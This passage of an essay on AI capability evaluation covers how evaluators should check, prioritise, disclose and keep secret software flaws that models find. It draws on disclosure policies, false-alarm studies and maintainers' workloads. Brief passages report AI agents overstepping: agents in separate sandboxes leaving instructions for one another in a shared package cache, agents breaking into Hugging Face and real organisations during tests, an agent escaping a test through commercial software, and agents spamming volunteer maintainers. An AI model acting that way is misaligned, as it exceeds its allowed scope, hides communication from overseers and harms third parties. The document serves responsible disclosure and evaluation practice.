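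Under the first method, the radiographers who operated the scanners flagged anything worrying they happened to notice. They had no special training in interpreting images and had not been told to search for problems. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, then checked what they had flagged. Under the second method, radiologists reviewed every scan. Neither group knew the other's opinions. The team wrote to every participant with a finding that a radiologist considered potentially serious, and used questionnaires and medical letters from about the next six months to establish the final diagnosis.

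The radiographers flagged 66 people. Radiologists agreed that 18 of them had a potentially serious finding, and 5 turned out to have a serious condition. The full review found potentially serious abnormalities in 179 people, of whom 21 had a serious condition. Those 21 were the 5 from the first method and 16 the radiographers had missed, including three with lung tumours and three with aortic aneurysms. But the full review also produced 145 more false alarms, about nine for every extra serious diagnosis.

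The false alarms did some harm. Nine in ten people with a finding then had further tests or treatment. Twelve people without a serious diagnosis had an invasive procedure or an operation, as did 11 people with a serious diagnosis. Family doctors gave an opinion on 75 patients with non-serious diagnoses and thought 34 of them were worse off overall. Even a correct alarm could be distressing, and one participant with a serious diagnosis wrote of feeling "mugged by medical technology."

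Of the 145 participants who answered, 142 were nevertheless glad that UK Biobank had told them. A Canadian study, *The impact of reporting magnetic resonance imaging incidental findings*, also suggests milder harm. Researchers told participants only about severe structural abnormalities, and 97% of those told reported no change in their quality of life, although half felt more stress.

UK Biobank chose to rely on its radiographers. *Factors associated with potentially serious incidental findings and with serious final diagnoses* (Gibson, Nolan and colleagues, 2019) covers the next 6,334 participants under that method. The method identified 104 people with potentially serious findings, 33 of whom (32%) had a serious condition, a much better proportion than the 12% from the full review. But those 33 were only 0.5% of everyone scanned, compared with 2.1% under the full review, which suggests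 that the radiographers were still missing about three quarters of the serious cases.

The 2018 study projected the results of both methods for all 100,000 participants. A full review would find serious conditions in about 2,100 people, compared with 500 under the radiographers' method, but it would raise 15,800 false alarms instead of 1,300. Gibson and colleagues defend the radiographers' method, arguing that a false alarm makes a healthy person worse off and uses up public health care, whereas a missed disease leaves the participant no worse off than before. That argument is hard to make about the 1,600 people whose serious conditions the radiographers would miss, though it is uncertain how many of them an earlier diagnosis would help.

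The argument for looking less is much weaker for evaluators than for radiologists. A radiologist who sees a shadow on a scan usually has to call the patient back to learn what it is, so the checking does the harm. An evaluator can examine a suspicious crash on its own machines without troubling anyone, discard the false alarms and tell maintainers only about the rest. The UK Biobank results still give evaluators good reason to be careful about what they report.

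Medical studies also show how unevenly the costs fall. In *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population*, follow-up for 15 people cost 44,988 Swiss francs in total. The median was 771 francs, but one person with a liver lesion accounted for 35,208. The time it takes to check software flaws may vary just as much, because one flaw that appears only on unusual hardware can take longer to confirm than dozens of simple crashes. A deliberate search can also be expensive. According to *Secondary (additional) findings from the 100,000 Genomes Project*, searching participants' genes for certain inherited risks and telling them the results cost £1.4 million in one part of England, or £8,680 for each clinically significant finding.

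### Anthropic's search of open-source software

Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for November 2025 to 2 November 2026 on a very large search for flaws in open-source programs, which the company carried out with its Claude models. The flaws were found by deliberate search rather than incidentally, but the figures are still good evidence of how much work it takes to get from a possible flaw flagged by a model to a repaired program.

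| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after the firms' review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. Six outside firms try to reproduce the candidates they receive, decide whether each is a real bug, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. A candidate counts as "valid" if a firm judges it to be a real bug, even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach. The 94.2% is therefore higher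 than the share of candidates that led to a useful new report. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

The figure also covers only the candidates that the firms reviewed. These candidates are not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look critical or highly severe, and the other 31,590 may contain a larger share of mistakes. Anthropic warns that the 3,225 reports it sent without outside review may include false positives. It sent some of these reports because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

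The firms confirmed 6,009 bugs, but their review led to only 1,862 reports. Duplicates probably explain part of the gap. In November, Anthropic lowered its totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of one another. But it also says that it and its partners have not yet reported many confirmed bugs because they lack the capacity. This backlog is a more serious problem than one of unreviewed candidates, because an evaluator that knows a flaw is real can no longer cite uncertainty as a reason not to report it.

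Checking hasn't kept up with the models either. In an early version of the figures, Anthropic had reported 1,596 of 23,019 candidates, and Garrity estimated that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear at that pace. By November the number of reports had more than tripled, but the number of unreported candidates had risen from about 21,400 to 32,900. Many of these will never deserve a report, but somebody has to check them to find the ones that do.

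### How many findings are false

Other studies report far more false alarms than Anthropic does. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran AI tools and conventional scanners on all or part of 24 active open-source projects and analysed 6,442 warnings. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, did best, with about 9% of its warnings false in C or C++ programs and 32% in Java programs. The figures were 74% and 82% for Anthropic's Claude Code, and mostly above 90% for tools that other researchers had built specifically to find flaws with language models.

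These numbers are rough. Codex gave only 22 warnings for C and C++ and 22 for Java, so one more mistake in either group would have raised its false-alarm rate by nearly five percentage points. Codex also did most of the labelling, including for its own warnings, although the researchers checked 621 labels by hand and found 94% of them correct. The models tested were less capable than Mythos Preview, which contributed to Anthropic's search.

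Li and colleagues explain many of the mistakes. Claude Code tended to report suspicious code before checking whether harmful data could reach it. CodeQL, a conventional scanner, produced 6,345 warnings about one program, gpac, and 4,827 of them had the same cause. The scanner flagged code that didn't check whether certain functions had returned nothing, but in that project those functions always return something. A reviewer who noticed this could dismiss thousands of warnings at once, so it helps to sort candidates by cause before checking them one at a time.

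Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, found false-positive rates of 10 to 50% for leading models. These rates are not comparable with Li and colleagues' mostly higher figures, because Li and colleagues counted the share of warnings that were wrong, while Dahiya and colleagues counted the share of harmless code samples that a model wrongly flagged. The two measures differ greatly when flaws are rare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the flawed samples in the test and flagged 43% of the harmless ones. About half the samples were flawed, so only about 30% of its warnings were wrong. In a program where 10 functions in 1,000 are flawed, the same model would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 430 others, so 98% of its warnings would be wrong. The company behind the study has an interest in the result, because its own specialised model performed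 best.

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a project that comes closer to what an evaluator has to do after a test. Over 31 days, AI agents reported about 171 candidate flaws in several software projects, and other agents tried to refute them. Some of these reviewers saw only the claim, so that the finder's reasoning wouldn't sway them. The process rejected about 79% of the candidates before disclosure.

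Agreement among the reviewers was a poor guide to whether a flaw was real. Ten of them unanimously confirmed a flaw in OpenSSL that would have let an attacker decode secret messages by sending altered copies and watching how the program responded. Another agent then compiled and tested OpenSSL and found that the flaw didn't exist. Reviewers also unanimously rejected a flaw in lcms2, a library for handling colour in images, that turned out to be real and received a CVE number. Agarwal now requires a practical test before any security flaw is disclosed.

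Differences in the evidence behind each candidate probably explain much of the disagreement among these studies. An input that crashes the current release almost always shows that something is wrong, even if the bug is minor or already known. An argument that some code looks dangerous is much weaker evidence, even if many models rate it as sound. An evaluator should therefore ask its agents for a working demonstration whenever this is safe, and treat a candidate without one as a lead to investigate.

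### A worked example

Suppose a test leaves 200 candidates after the team has rerun every input on current software and removed the obvious duplicates. Li and colleagues spent more than 150 hours inspecting 355 reports by hand, or at least 25 minutes each, which is a reasonable guess for a first check. Assume also that each real flaw takes another six hours to reproduce properly, rate and write up, and that an hour of skilled work costs $100. These last two figures are only illustrative. If a share *p* of the candidates is real, the hours needed are

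200 × 25/60 + 200 × *p* × 6 = 83 + 1,200*p*

| Share that is real | Real flaws | Total hours | Total cost | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 323 | $32,300 | $810 |
| 40% | 80 | 563 | $56,300 | $700 |
| 94% | 188 | 1,211 | $121,100 | $640 |

The first row uses a rate close to the share of candidates that survived Agarwal's review. The second uses a rate close to the share of GPT-5's crashes that Wang and colleagues confirmed as separate zero-days, and the third uses Anthropic's rate.

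On these assumptions, a more accurate model lowers the cost of confirming each real flaw but raises the total cost, because real flaws take much longer to deal with than false alarms. The 160 false alarms in the first row take only 67 hours, but that assumes people can dismiss a false alarm quickly, and the imaginary flaw in OpenSSL shows that they sometimes can't. If the first check took three hours on average, this step would cost $60,000 before anyone had written a report.

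Wang and colleagues put the fees for running a model through all of CyberGym, without extended reasoning, at about $3,000. Checking the results in the middle row would cost nearly 19 times as much.

A team can estimate what share of its candidates are real by checking a random sample first. If 12 of 30 prove real, the true share is probably between a quarter and three fifths, which is precise enough to tell whether the money will last. The sample has to be random because checking only the most convincing candidates would give too high an estimate.

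### When cost limits the duty

The team can do the most important work without finishing everything. Suppose that 8 of the 80 real flaws in the middle row are serious. If the team gives all 200 candidates a first check but completes the work only on those 8, it needs 131 hours, or about $13,100. The remaining 72 flaws would take another 432 hours. The duty of rescue is strong for the 8 serious flaws and much weaker for the other 72. The team could work through those later or, if the maintainers agree, pass them on in a shorter form.

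A person should decide which flaws are serious. Garrity notes that, by Anthropic's own account, Claude rated flaws as more severe than human reviewers did, and Agarwal's reviewers lowered the severity score in 8 of the 9 cases he measured. The team can still use a model's ranking to decide what to check first, as long as it also checks some of the lowest-ranked candidates.

Whether the cost is bearable depends on the evaluator. For a large AI laboratory, $56,300 is trivial. For a university group with a $60,000 grant, it would end the project, and Koplin and colleagues think the duty stops at that point. The $13,100 for the serious flaws would strain the group's budget but wouldn't stop its research, so the group should normally pay it.

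If a small trial shows that a team lacks the resources to check the results and the team runs the full test anyway, it can't fairly use that lack as an excuse for leaving them unchecked. A team that finds far more possible hazards than it had reason to expect has a better excuse, but it should still look for an organization with enough staff to check them, such as a national response team.

An evaluator should search what its own test produced, but it has no general duty to audit strangers' software. If searching is a duty because it takes little effort, anyone with access to a strong model might seem obliged to examine every program in the world. But the worked example shows that the effort grows once somebody has to check the results. The evaluator's own logs are also a special case because they already exist, few other people can read them, and they may contain working exploits that the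 evaluator created.

### Who should pay

At present the evaluator usually pays to check the results, which gives it a reason not to look for flaws. Each one it finds in its logs creates more work and doesn't help it measure the score it set out to measure.

An AI developer that commissions a test should pay for checking the results, because it profits from the model. Before the test begins, the contract should set aside money for a specified number of hours of checking. A fee for each confirmed flaw would tempt reviewers to confirm doubtful ones, and a payment that the developer approves afterwards would let it cut off the work if the results became embarrassing.

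It is reasonable for software vendors to pay to check reports about their own products, but volunteer maintainers would have to do that work for free. An evaluator that sends volunteers unchecked reports of possible flaws saves money by using their unpaid time, much as an imaging study that reports every shadow leaves the health service to pay for the follow-up. It should do this only if the maintainers have asked for unchecked reports, or if a flaw looks so dangerous that waiting for a proper check would be worse.

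Independent university groups often have no client who could pay for checking results. Public funders are the obvious source of money, because everyone who uses a repaired program benefits. Gibson and colleagues note that major research funders already require imaging studies to have a policy on incidental findings. Funders of AI evaluation could require a similar policy and include the cost of checking in the grant, or pay for a team of reviewers shared by several small groups.

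## Reporting a flaw to those who can fix it

An evaluator who has confirmed a flaw has to tell someone who can fix it. Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maintainer or vendor privately, then telling the public after a period called the disclosure window. In November 2026, Anthropic and Google announced shorter windows because they expect other people's AI models to find the same flaws soon. Many maintainers were already struggling with the reports they had.

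### Finding the right contact

Projects differ in how they want to receive reports, and they may not read one sent another way. The curl project, whose data-transfer software runs on billions of devices, takes reports through a form on the website HackerOne and generally refuses them by email. It closed the form for all of July 2026. Its founder had announced the closure in June, telling people that anything they found would have to wait (Stenberg 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). One person wrote to his private address anyway, and he ignored the message.

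The Linux kernel takes reports of security flaws only by email. Its guide, *Security bugs*, tells people reporting a flaw to write to the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel, whom a script can identify from the name of the faulty file. Flaws in different parts need separate messages because different people will work on them. The kernel's security team can't sign confidentiality agreements, so an evaluator whose contract requires everyone who hears of a finding to sign one couldn't report to that team, and should change the contract before the test.

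### Writing the report

The kernel's developers require every report to include the exact version affected, a description of the problem, the conditions under which it occurs, and a reproducer. A reproducer is a way to trigger the flaw and confirm that it happened, such as a short script. The exact version matters because many reports concern bugs that are already fixed.

An evaluator usually has all this in its logs and may be tempted to let a model write it up. Maintainers complain that such reports are far too long. *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* describes reports the length of a blog post, with more than five headings, that take longer to assess whether or not the flaw is real. Stenberg, in *ignore the slop*, asks for a first paragraph in which a person briefly explains the problem, with the full report below it. For an invented file server, that paragraph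 could read:

> Anyone on the network can read other users' files on version 4.2.1 without logging in, by putting two dots in a file name. The 12-line script below shows this on a default installation. An AI model found the flaw, and I ran the script myself on 2 March.

The last sentence is the label disclosing that AI was involved. Stenberg writes that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI, so a maintainer now learns little from the label alone. Knowing that a person has reproduced the flaw is more useful to her. An evaluator should also say whether the public can already use the model that found the flaw. If the model is due for release in six weeks, the maintainer has a reason to finish the repair by then.

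The report should avoid guesses about how bad an attack could be. Models often exaggerate severity, and kernel developers ask for plain facts about what the flaw lets someone do. The sender also has to stay available for questions. This is harder for an evaluator than for a lone researcher, because the test may have ended and its staff moved to another project. The evaluator should name someone who will answer questions until the maintainers fix the flaw.

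### Agreeing a pace

If a test finds sixty flaws in one project, the maintainers could overlook the worst ones if they receive all sixty at once. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to contacting a project before sending a large batch and trying to agree on a pace the maintainers can sustain. Flaws that attackers are already using are exempt, so Anthropic can report those immediately.

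Pacing reports protects maintainers, but it leaves users exposed to flaws the evaluator hasn't yet reported. If the project accepts five reports a month, the maintainers won't hear about the last five of the sixty flaws for eleven months. A disclosure window that starts when a flaw is reported doesn't include this delay. The evaluator should therefore report the most dangerous flaws first and tell the maintainers how many remain, so that they can ask for help or accept reports faster.

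Agents shouldn't make these contacts on their own. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes an agent that had to apologise to a project and promised to read project policies before contributing again, but by then it had already taken up the volunteers' time.

### Three disclosure policies

Anthropic's new time limits apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no time limits. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used products, changed its rules on 13 November 2026, and Silvanovich (2026) explains the new rules in *Policy and Disclosure*.

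| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from report to publication | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, or sooner if a patch comes out | No fixed time | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
| Flaws under attack | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent | Follows a separate Google policy |
| Extra time for a slow repair | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | Open-ended | Only in rare cases |
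| No answer | Outside coordinator after 15 days, then publication on schedule | May tell the authorities or the public | Publication on schedule |
| Time for users to install a patch | Usually 30 days before full technical details | No fixed time | Whatever remains of the window |
| Software covered | Open-source, and closed-source that Anthropic has authorisation to study | Open-source and commercial | Any product in which the team reports a flaw |

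If Anthropic, Project Zero and OpenAI each reported a critical flaw on 1 March 2027 and the maintainer never replied, they would publish at different times. Anthropic would turn to a coordinator, an organisation that puts finders in touch with vendors, on 16 March and publish the flaw on 31 March. Project Zero would publish on 30 April. OpenAI might publish sooner, later or not at all.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) defends open-ended timelines because models will find more complex bugs, which may take longer to repair. This is considerate to maintainers, but it sets no deadline for a vendor that would rather not repair a flaw. OpenAI can still publish if a vendor hasn't been diligent, though it alone decides whether that is the case. OpenAI also states in the policy that nobody may rely on it.

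Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about how soon to publish full technical details after a patch. Anthropic normally waits 30 days so that users have time to install the patch. Silvanovich argues that such a delay creates a false sense of secrecy, because attackers with language models can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Project Zero used to add 30 days for installation but no longer does. A vendor still benefits from finishing early, since a patch on day 10 of a 30-day window gives users 20 days to install it before Project Zero publishes.

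They also disagree about severity. Project Zero ignores it when setting deadlines because, as Silvanovich argues, a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives maintainers less time to fix the worst flaws. Silvanovich's point is sound, but severity does affect how much harm an attack would do, which makes a critical flaw more urgent to repair and more dangerous to publish before it's repaired. The best argument for Anthropic's rule is that maintainers can put critical repairs ahead of their other work, which is true only if there are few of them.

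### Flaws found during capability evaluations

None of the three policies mentions capability evaluations. Anthropic's applies to flaws that Anthropic discovers, so it should cover a flaw in open-source software that turns up when its own staff test a model. It doesn't cover a flaw in commercial software that Anthropic isn't authorised to study. If a model attacking a simulated company found an unknown flaw in Windows, Anthropic could still report it to Microsoft, but the policy wouldn't commit Anthropic to a deadline or a human check. This gap is awkward because an agent that escapes from a test may well do so through commercial software that the evaluator only uses.

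OpenAI's policy fits better because it covers flaws found through the company's own use of other people's software, and its list of methods ends with "other methods as appropriate". The list also includes evaluations of third-party software, but these are checks on products OpenAI uses, not tests of its models. Project Zero's rules apply to what that team reports, so if another part of Google found a flaw while testing a Gemini model, the deadline might depend on which team sent the report.

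None of the three policies covers a flaw that an outside evaluator finds, even with one of these companies' models, unless the evaluator hands it over to the company. Outside evaluators therefore need policies of their own. They could close most of this gap with one sentence stating that the policy applies to any flaw in third-party software found while testing a model, whatever the test was meant to measure.

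### Will others find the same flaw?

A long disclosure window makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) drops that assumption, reporting that different finders are discovering the same flaws more often as models improve, though it gives no figure.

The Linux developers' guide tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers keep reporting the same bugs to the security team, often on the same day. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to TechRadar's *Almost entirely unmanageable*. Willy Tarreau (2026), another kernel developer, concluded on an open-source security mailing list that keeping bugs private for a time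 now works against security, since users stay exposed for as long as nobody acts. A firm called ROI AI (2026) replied on the same list that it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate.

Echo, a security vendor, tested the question more directly by giving the same code from three widely used projects to Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The models produced 446 findings, according to *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026). Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach, which left 121 potential issues. Only one of these appeared in all three models' results, while 20 appeared in two models' results and 100 in just one model's.

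An attacker needs only one model that finds the flaw, so the risk to secrecy depends on how often a flaw found by one model is also found by another. The one-in-121 figure makes an evaluator's finding seem almost certain to stay secret because it counts only issues that all three models found. Counting each model separately, there were 3 + 40 + 100 = 143 findings, and at least one other model also found 43 of them (30%). The chance that a particular second model had found the same issue was about 16%.

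Attackers can also search more than once. If each new search had an independent 16% chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one of ten searches would find it is

1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 83%

The true figure would be lower, because some flaws are much harder to find than others, and a flaw that nine searches have missed is probably a hard one. But repeated searches are affordable. Echo's search cost about $22 with GLM-5.3 and $303 with Mythos, so an attacker could run GLM-5.3 almost fourteen times for the price of one Mythos search.

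Chance may explain part of the low overlap. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned the same code five times under identical conditions. About half of the findings that didn't match the test's list of known flaws appeared in only one scan, although 85% of the known flaws that a model found appeared in all five. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could rediscover flaws that AI had found earlier. Repeating the scans turned up more of these flaws, and dividing the scans among different models turned up still more. The models were given the faulty files, so they didn't have to work out where to look.

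Echo's result is therefore good evidence that a single search with one model misses a lot. But it tells us little about whether attackers will miss a particular flaw, because it doesn't account for how many people are searching, which programs they choose or how likely they are to use the same model as the evaluator. Torvalds was describing many people using similar tools to search one famous program. A hobby project may attract no searches, as Lucas Holt (2026), who maintains a small operating system, pointed out in the mailing-list discussion.

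Evaluators also often have the advantage of testing a model that isn't public yet. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three other models could find six flaws associated with Anthropic's Mythos when given the right file to search. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. Those models are now old, but the experiment suggests that a new model can, for a while, find flaws that its predecessors can't. For an evaluator, the date when outsiders will get a comparable model is often a better guide to the deadline than a standard 30 or 90 days.

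### When a shorter window helps users

Shortening the disclosure window helps if it gets the flaw fixed sooner. But if the maintainer misses the deadline, publication reveals an unpatched flaw to every attacker. The table shows how this tradeoff depends on the risk of attackers finding the flaw on their own. It assumes that this risk is the same each day, that attackers are certain to learn of the flaw once it is published, and that users can't protect themselves without a patch.

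| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw within 90 days | Chance within 30 days | Reduction in risk if the maintainer repairs it on day 30 instead of day 90 | Increase in risk if it becomes public on day 30 but the repair still takes until day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 13 percentage points | 80 percentage points |
| 80% | 42% | 38 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

In the first row, a 30-day window protects users overall only if it makes at least six maintainers speed up for every one who misses the deadline. In the second row, it is worthwhile even if nearly two maintainers miss the deadline for every one who speeds up. So the case for 30 days is strong for a flaw in Linux that many people's tools will find, but weak for one in an obscure program maintained by one volunteer.

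Some maintainers will certainly miss the new 30-day deadline. Anthropic already holds reports of critical and high-severity flaws that have gone past its old 90-day limit without becoming public, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, observes that these flaws have outlasted a deadline three times as long. Vendors told Project Zero that an abrupt change would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that a tight deadline could pull staff away from worse flaws reported by others, or lead vendors who couldn't meet it to stop trying. Project Zero is phasing in its shorter deadlines for these reasons, which seems wiser than making the change in one step, as Anthropic did.

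Curl's month-long break from reading reports shows how a fixed disclosure schedule can go wrong. If Anthropic's new rules had applied, a critical report sent on 1 July 2026 would have become public on 31 July, three days before the project resumed reading reports. Anthropic allows itself to adjust deadlines in unusual circumstances, and a volunteer's announced holiday should count as one. During the wait, the evaluator can ask a national response team to help find someone else who could fix the program.

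### The maintainers' workload

Stenberg has worked on curl full-time since 2019. In the spring of 2026, he wrote that the project was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. He was spending almost all his days on them, and for the first time his wife had raised concerns about his working hours. By then, the false reports that AI used to produce had practically disappeared. The new reports were mostly accurate, and harder to deal with because he couldn't dismiss them.

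*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October, estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, with better reports taking longer. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, repairing it is usually quick. If an evaluator sends a project fifty reports and each takes four hours to assess, the maintainers have 200 hours of work, or five weeks for someone working full-time. Holt has a day job and can't repair anything during working hours. He doesn't expect to get 90 days to fix a flaw, but he would like a few days.

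Curl's team came back from its month off relieved and rested. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg recalls that the team kept supporting its paying customers throughout July, which might have prompted worried companies to sign up, but none did. He takes this to mean that companies weren't worried. They may also have assumed, as companies that depend on free software often do, that somebody else would take care of it. Stenberg knew of no harm from the pause, but he was writing on the day it ended, too early to be sure.

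### Are vulnerability reports still special?

Filippo Valsorda, a former head of the security team for the programming language Go, used to teach new members that maintainers may ignore ordinary bug reports but must answer security reports. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) explains that security reports deserved this treatment because they gave maintainers two things they needed to protect their users, insight that few people had and confidentiality, which allowed time to fix the flaw before attackers knew about it. In return, maintainers owed the reporter a prompt answer and credit.

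He thinks both have lost their value. Maintainers can run a model themselves and get much the same findings, and so can attackers, who no longer need to wait for publication. The ability to tell real flaws from false ones is now scarce, and an outsider's judgement doesn't help with that unless the maintainers already trust the outsider. Without that trust, reading strangers' reports is no better than reading a model's raw output. He admits this feels wrong. A few days earlier he had argued that curl's pause went too far, but he could no longer find a reason to think that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

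Stenberg takes nearly the opposite view, despite the pause. He argues that curl can't in good faith ignore a proven flaw, because that would leave its users exposed. But this doesn't quite answer Valsorda, who also wants maintainers to find and fix real flaws but doubts that strangers' reports are the best place to look for them.

Echo's results are a better reply. If two models find mostly different flaws, a maintainer who runs one will miss most of what a reporter finds with the other. Reports from careful evaluators also differ from the ones Valsorda has in mind, because someone has already removed the false findings. The maintainer doesn't have to trust the evaluator's judgement if she can run a short script and watch her program fail. When the model is unreleased, neither she nor an attacker can use it to find the same flaw. Valsorda expects openly available models to catch up within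 one to three months, but that is enough time to repair most flaws.

Valsorda is largely right about unchecked findings from models anyone can use, but his argument mostly fails for confirmed findings from models few people can use. It also concerns what maintainers owe reporters. Even if maintainers owe a stranger no answer, the evaluator still owes users a reasonable effort to get a serious flaw fixed, and sending a report it knows nobody has time to read doesn't meet that duty.

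### Fixing or funding

If reports alone no longer get flaws repaired, an evaluator that can afford it may have to help with the repair or pay for it. How much it should do depends on how it found the flaws. A university group that happens to find one flaw while testing something else has done enough if it sends a clear report and answers questions. An evaluator that deliberately searches hundreds of projects creates much of the maintainers' extra work, and should budget for their time as well as its own. At $100 an hour, the 200 hours in the example above would cost $20,000.

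AI developers have the strongest reason to pay, because their models make flaws easier for everyone to find and maintainers do much of the resulting work. Anthropic offers maintainers of important open-source projects free scans of their code and, if they qualify, six months of its Claude Ultra subscription. The subscription may help them write repairs, but the scans give them more findings to check, and neither provides an income. Maintainers had repaired only 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by early November, so the same money might protect more users if it paid people to assess and repair what its models have already found. Stenberg asks companies to fund such work by buying support contracts, so that curl can employ more developers.

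A maintainer who depends on an AI company's money may hesitate to complain about its reports or to reject a doubtful one. AI companies could reduce this risk by paying into a shared fund that somebody else manages. A volunteer also may not want a second job, even a paid one, so for some small projects the more useful offer is an experienced programmer who will do the work under the maintainer's direction.

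### Should evaluators attach patches?

Holt thinks anyone who publicly discloses a flaw should at least use their AI to write a proposed patch. The kernel developers also want a proposed patch, if the reporter has tested it. Anthropic includes one with its reports when it can, and labels it with its origin.

The security company 1Password tested how good such patches are. For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six serious flaws, including ones in Linux and Chrome, that had become public between March and May 2026. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair the flaws under varying conditions, sometimes with misleading information about the cause. The models produced 6,480 patches, and the team excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official repair. 1Password's *How information quality impacts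 LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the following results for the remaining 6,080.

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Repaired the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Repaired the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Accurate information about the flaw and how to repair it raised the share of clean repairs only to 31%, and wrong information lowered it to 15%. More than a third of the patches that repaired the flaw were fragile. When repairing a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, the models often filtered dangerous characters out of the user's input but kept the unsafe component that the input reached. The filtering stopped the attack the models had seen, but a differently written attack might still have worked.

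These figures are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary bug. The researchers chose flaws that required changes to several files or parts of a program, and critics told 1Password that its limits on the models may have hurt their performance. Newer models may also do better. The exact percentages are uncertain too, because the grading relied heavily on the same two models, which checked each other's work. But the main difficulty also appears outside this study. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that AI patches can stop a crash without fixing the underlying bug, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference.

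People make this mistake too. CyberGym found 18 older patches that had only partly repaired the flaws they were meant to fix. In the mailing-list discussion, Brian May (2026) answered Holt's suggestion with an example from Debian, a version of Linux. In 2006, a small, reasonable-looking change to Debian's OpenSSL made the encryption keys it generated easy to guess. A bad patch can be worse than none, because people stop worrying about the flaw.

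An evaluator should attach a patch only after testing it. The patch has to stop the original exploit and several variations, and the patched program has to pass its own tests. Someone who understands that kind of code should then read the patch and check that it removes the cause of the flaw. A model can write a patch for two or three dollars, so nearly all the cost is in this checking. An evaluator that can't check a patch should describe the likely cause and leave the repair to the maintainer.

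For a project like curl, where the team fixes flaws quickly once it understands them, a good reproducer may save more time than a patch. A one-person project has more to gain from a patch but is less able to check it. With a 30-day deadline approaching, a tired volunteer may accept code she hasn't had time to understand, so an evaluator that sends her a patch should also offer her more time to review it.

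## Keeping a finding secret and publishing the test results

While a maintainer works on a fix, the evaluator still has a working way to break into other people's computers. The evaluator usually also has a test result to announce, and an impressive result may well depend on a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

### Where copies of an exploit end up

The obvious copy of the exploit is in the agent's transcript, but the finished version is also on the disk of the machine the agent worked on and in any backups. The model's provider may keep its own record of the exchange. If the staff use a second model to search the transcripts for overlooked flaws, that model's provider receives the exploit too. Somebody has probably pasted part of it into a chat message to ask a colleague whether it looks real.

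Agents can make unplanned copies of a finding. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents that ran in separate, isolated environments but left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, which stores software to install. An exploit could pass between test runs the same way, so an evaluator should give each run against current software its own storage.

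A laboratory that trains models on records of earlier tasks could accidentally train one on the flaw, and the new model might then describe it to a customer who asks about the same program. Nobody knows how likely a model is to remember one transcript, but leaving it out has almost no downside. Transcripts that reveal an unfixed flaw should stay out of training until most users have the fix, and an outside evaluator should get the model's provider to promise this in writing.

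The few people who need the exploit itself include the person who confirms the flaw and whoever answers the maintainer's questions. The client can learn that its model broke into a widely used server, how long that took and what it cost, without receiving the steps. Press staff need only the embargo date. The team can move the exploit to an encrypted store, leave a reference number in its place in the transcript, and log everyone who opens it.

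Deleting all records after the test would protect the secret better, but they may be needed later. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found three incidents involving real organisations, the earliest from April, and could do so only because it had kept the runs.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

In 2026 several teams used AI to audit PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and found two critical flaws. They were looking for flaws rather than measuring a model, but an evaluator who found something this serious would also have to keep it secret.

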